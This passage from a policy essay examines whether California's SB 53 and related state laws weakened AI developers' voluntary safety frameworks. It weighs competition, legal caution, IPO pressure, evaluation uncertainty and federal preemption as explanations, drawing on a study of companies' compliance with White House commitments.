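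The last change came less than two months after the law took effect, as crowding out would predict. But all three companies had made some of their promises conditional on what their competitors did before Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and Anthropic had been loosening its promise since 2024. The February change continued a trend that the law cannot have started, although developers may have been preparing for such a law since the debate over SB 1047.

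Both companies set limits on the new conditions. OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve any release justified largely by the risk from competitors' systems. People at both companies seem to have expected to be tempted to use competition as an excuse.

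In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its framework and said it would deal with it through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is much the same problem, to its own framework. Both companies faced the same prospect of state regulation, so differences in judgement or circumstances must explain at least part of what they did.

A company could keep its framework's wording while ignoring it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept commitments made from 2023 onwards, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

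Those commitments carried no fines, so the scores give some idea of how well companies keep promises that depend on goodwill and reputation. A company could score low because it did the work without disclosing it, which is particularly likely for security. If researchers scored the same companies again under the state laws, they could see whether disclosure had improved, but they would need evidence from inside the companies to learn why. The Illinois auditors will have better access, but they will not start until 2028 and will have no audits from before the law for comparison.

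### Other explanations for weaker promises

Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because of competition, and the money involved makes this believable. If a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue paused for a month and lost just 1 percent of that month's revenue, it would lose about $42 million. California's fine for breaking the commitment is at most $1 million. If the company was weighing costs, the potential loss from pausing would have mattered far more than the fine.

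This argument counts against the idea that Anthropic was mainly avoiding fines, but less against crowding out, because the experiments that found the largest drops in motivation often involved small penalties. A $1 million fine could in principle have led Anthropic's leaders to see the pause as one more legal obligation, to keep or drop as it suited the business, but none of their known statements suggest that it did.

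Legal caution is harder to dismiss. A company's lawyers might worry less about the fine than about a later negligence suit, in which a broken promise would help the victims. They would recommend vaguer wording even if everyone at the company cared as much about safety as before. Selling shares to the public adds to this pressure, because investors can sue over misleading statements about safety. Anthropic filed to go public eight months after it changed its framework. It may have been preparing to do so by February, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

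Developers have also learned more about the risks. They wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for catastrophic danger, and some of the early thresholds may have been impossible to measure. Anthropic said in its June proposals that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline and that it was more confident about some parts of its plan than others. A company that had promised more certainty than it could deliver would have a good reason to rewrite the promise, but also an excuse to weaken it.

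In March 2026, according to PPC Land, the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws. This made the new laws a less certain threat. A developer that expected SB 53 to be overridden might not have changed its behaviour much in either direction.

Some of what developers did in 2026 looks more like crowding in, where liability strengthens a developer's own commitment to safety. No state law required OpenAI to pause training or Anthropic to offer independent evaluators access. But OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, which would have both frightened people who cared about safety and exposed the company to lawsuits. Fear of liability, a stronger commitment to safety and concern for its reputation could each have led to the pauses.

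To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without the new legal exposure. There are too few developers near the state laws' revenue threshold to compare those just above it with those just below, and the smaller ones differ in many other ways. It might be more practical to compare one company's work on the promises a state can enforce with its work on those it can't. If safety work declined only where the state could fine the company, competition would be a poor explanation. Researchers would also need to know what staff did, not just what the company published.

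The laws may also have changed too little to have a visible effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law. SB 1047 failed, and the immunity proposed in SB 3444 has not become law so far. The laws that passed leave damages unchanged, so the only new penalties developers face are small fines for breaking promises they wrote themselves. No one has yet observed how they would respond to a new law that could cost them billions.
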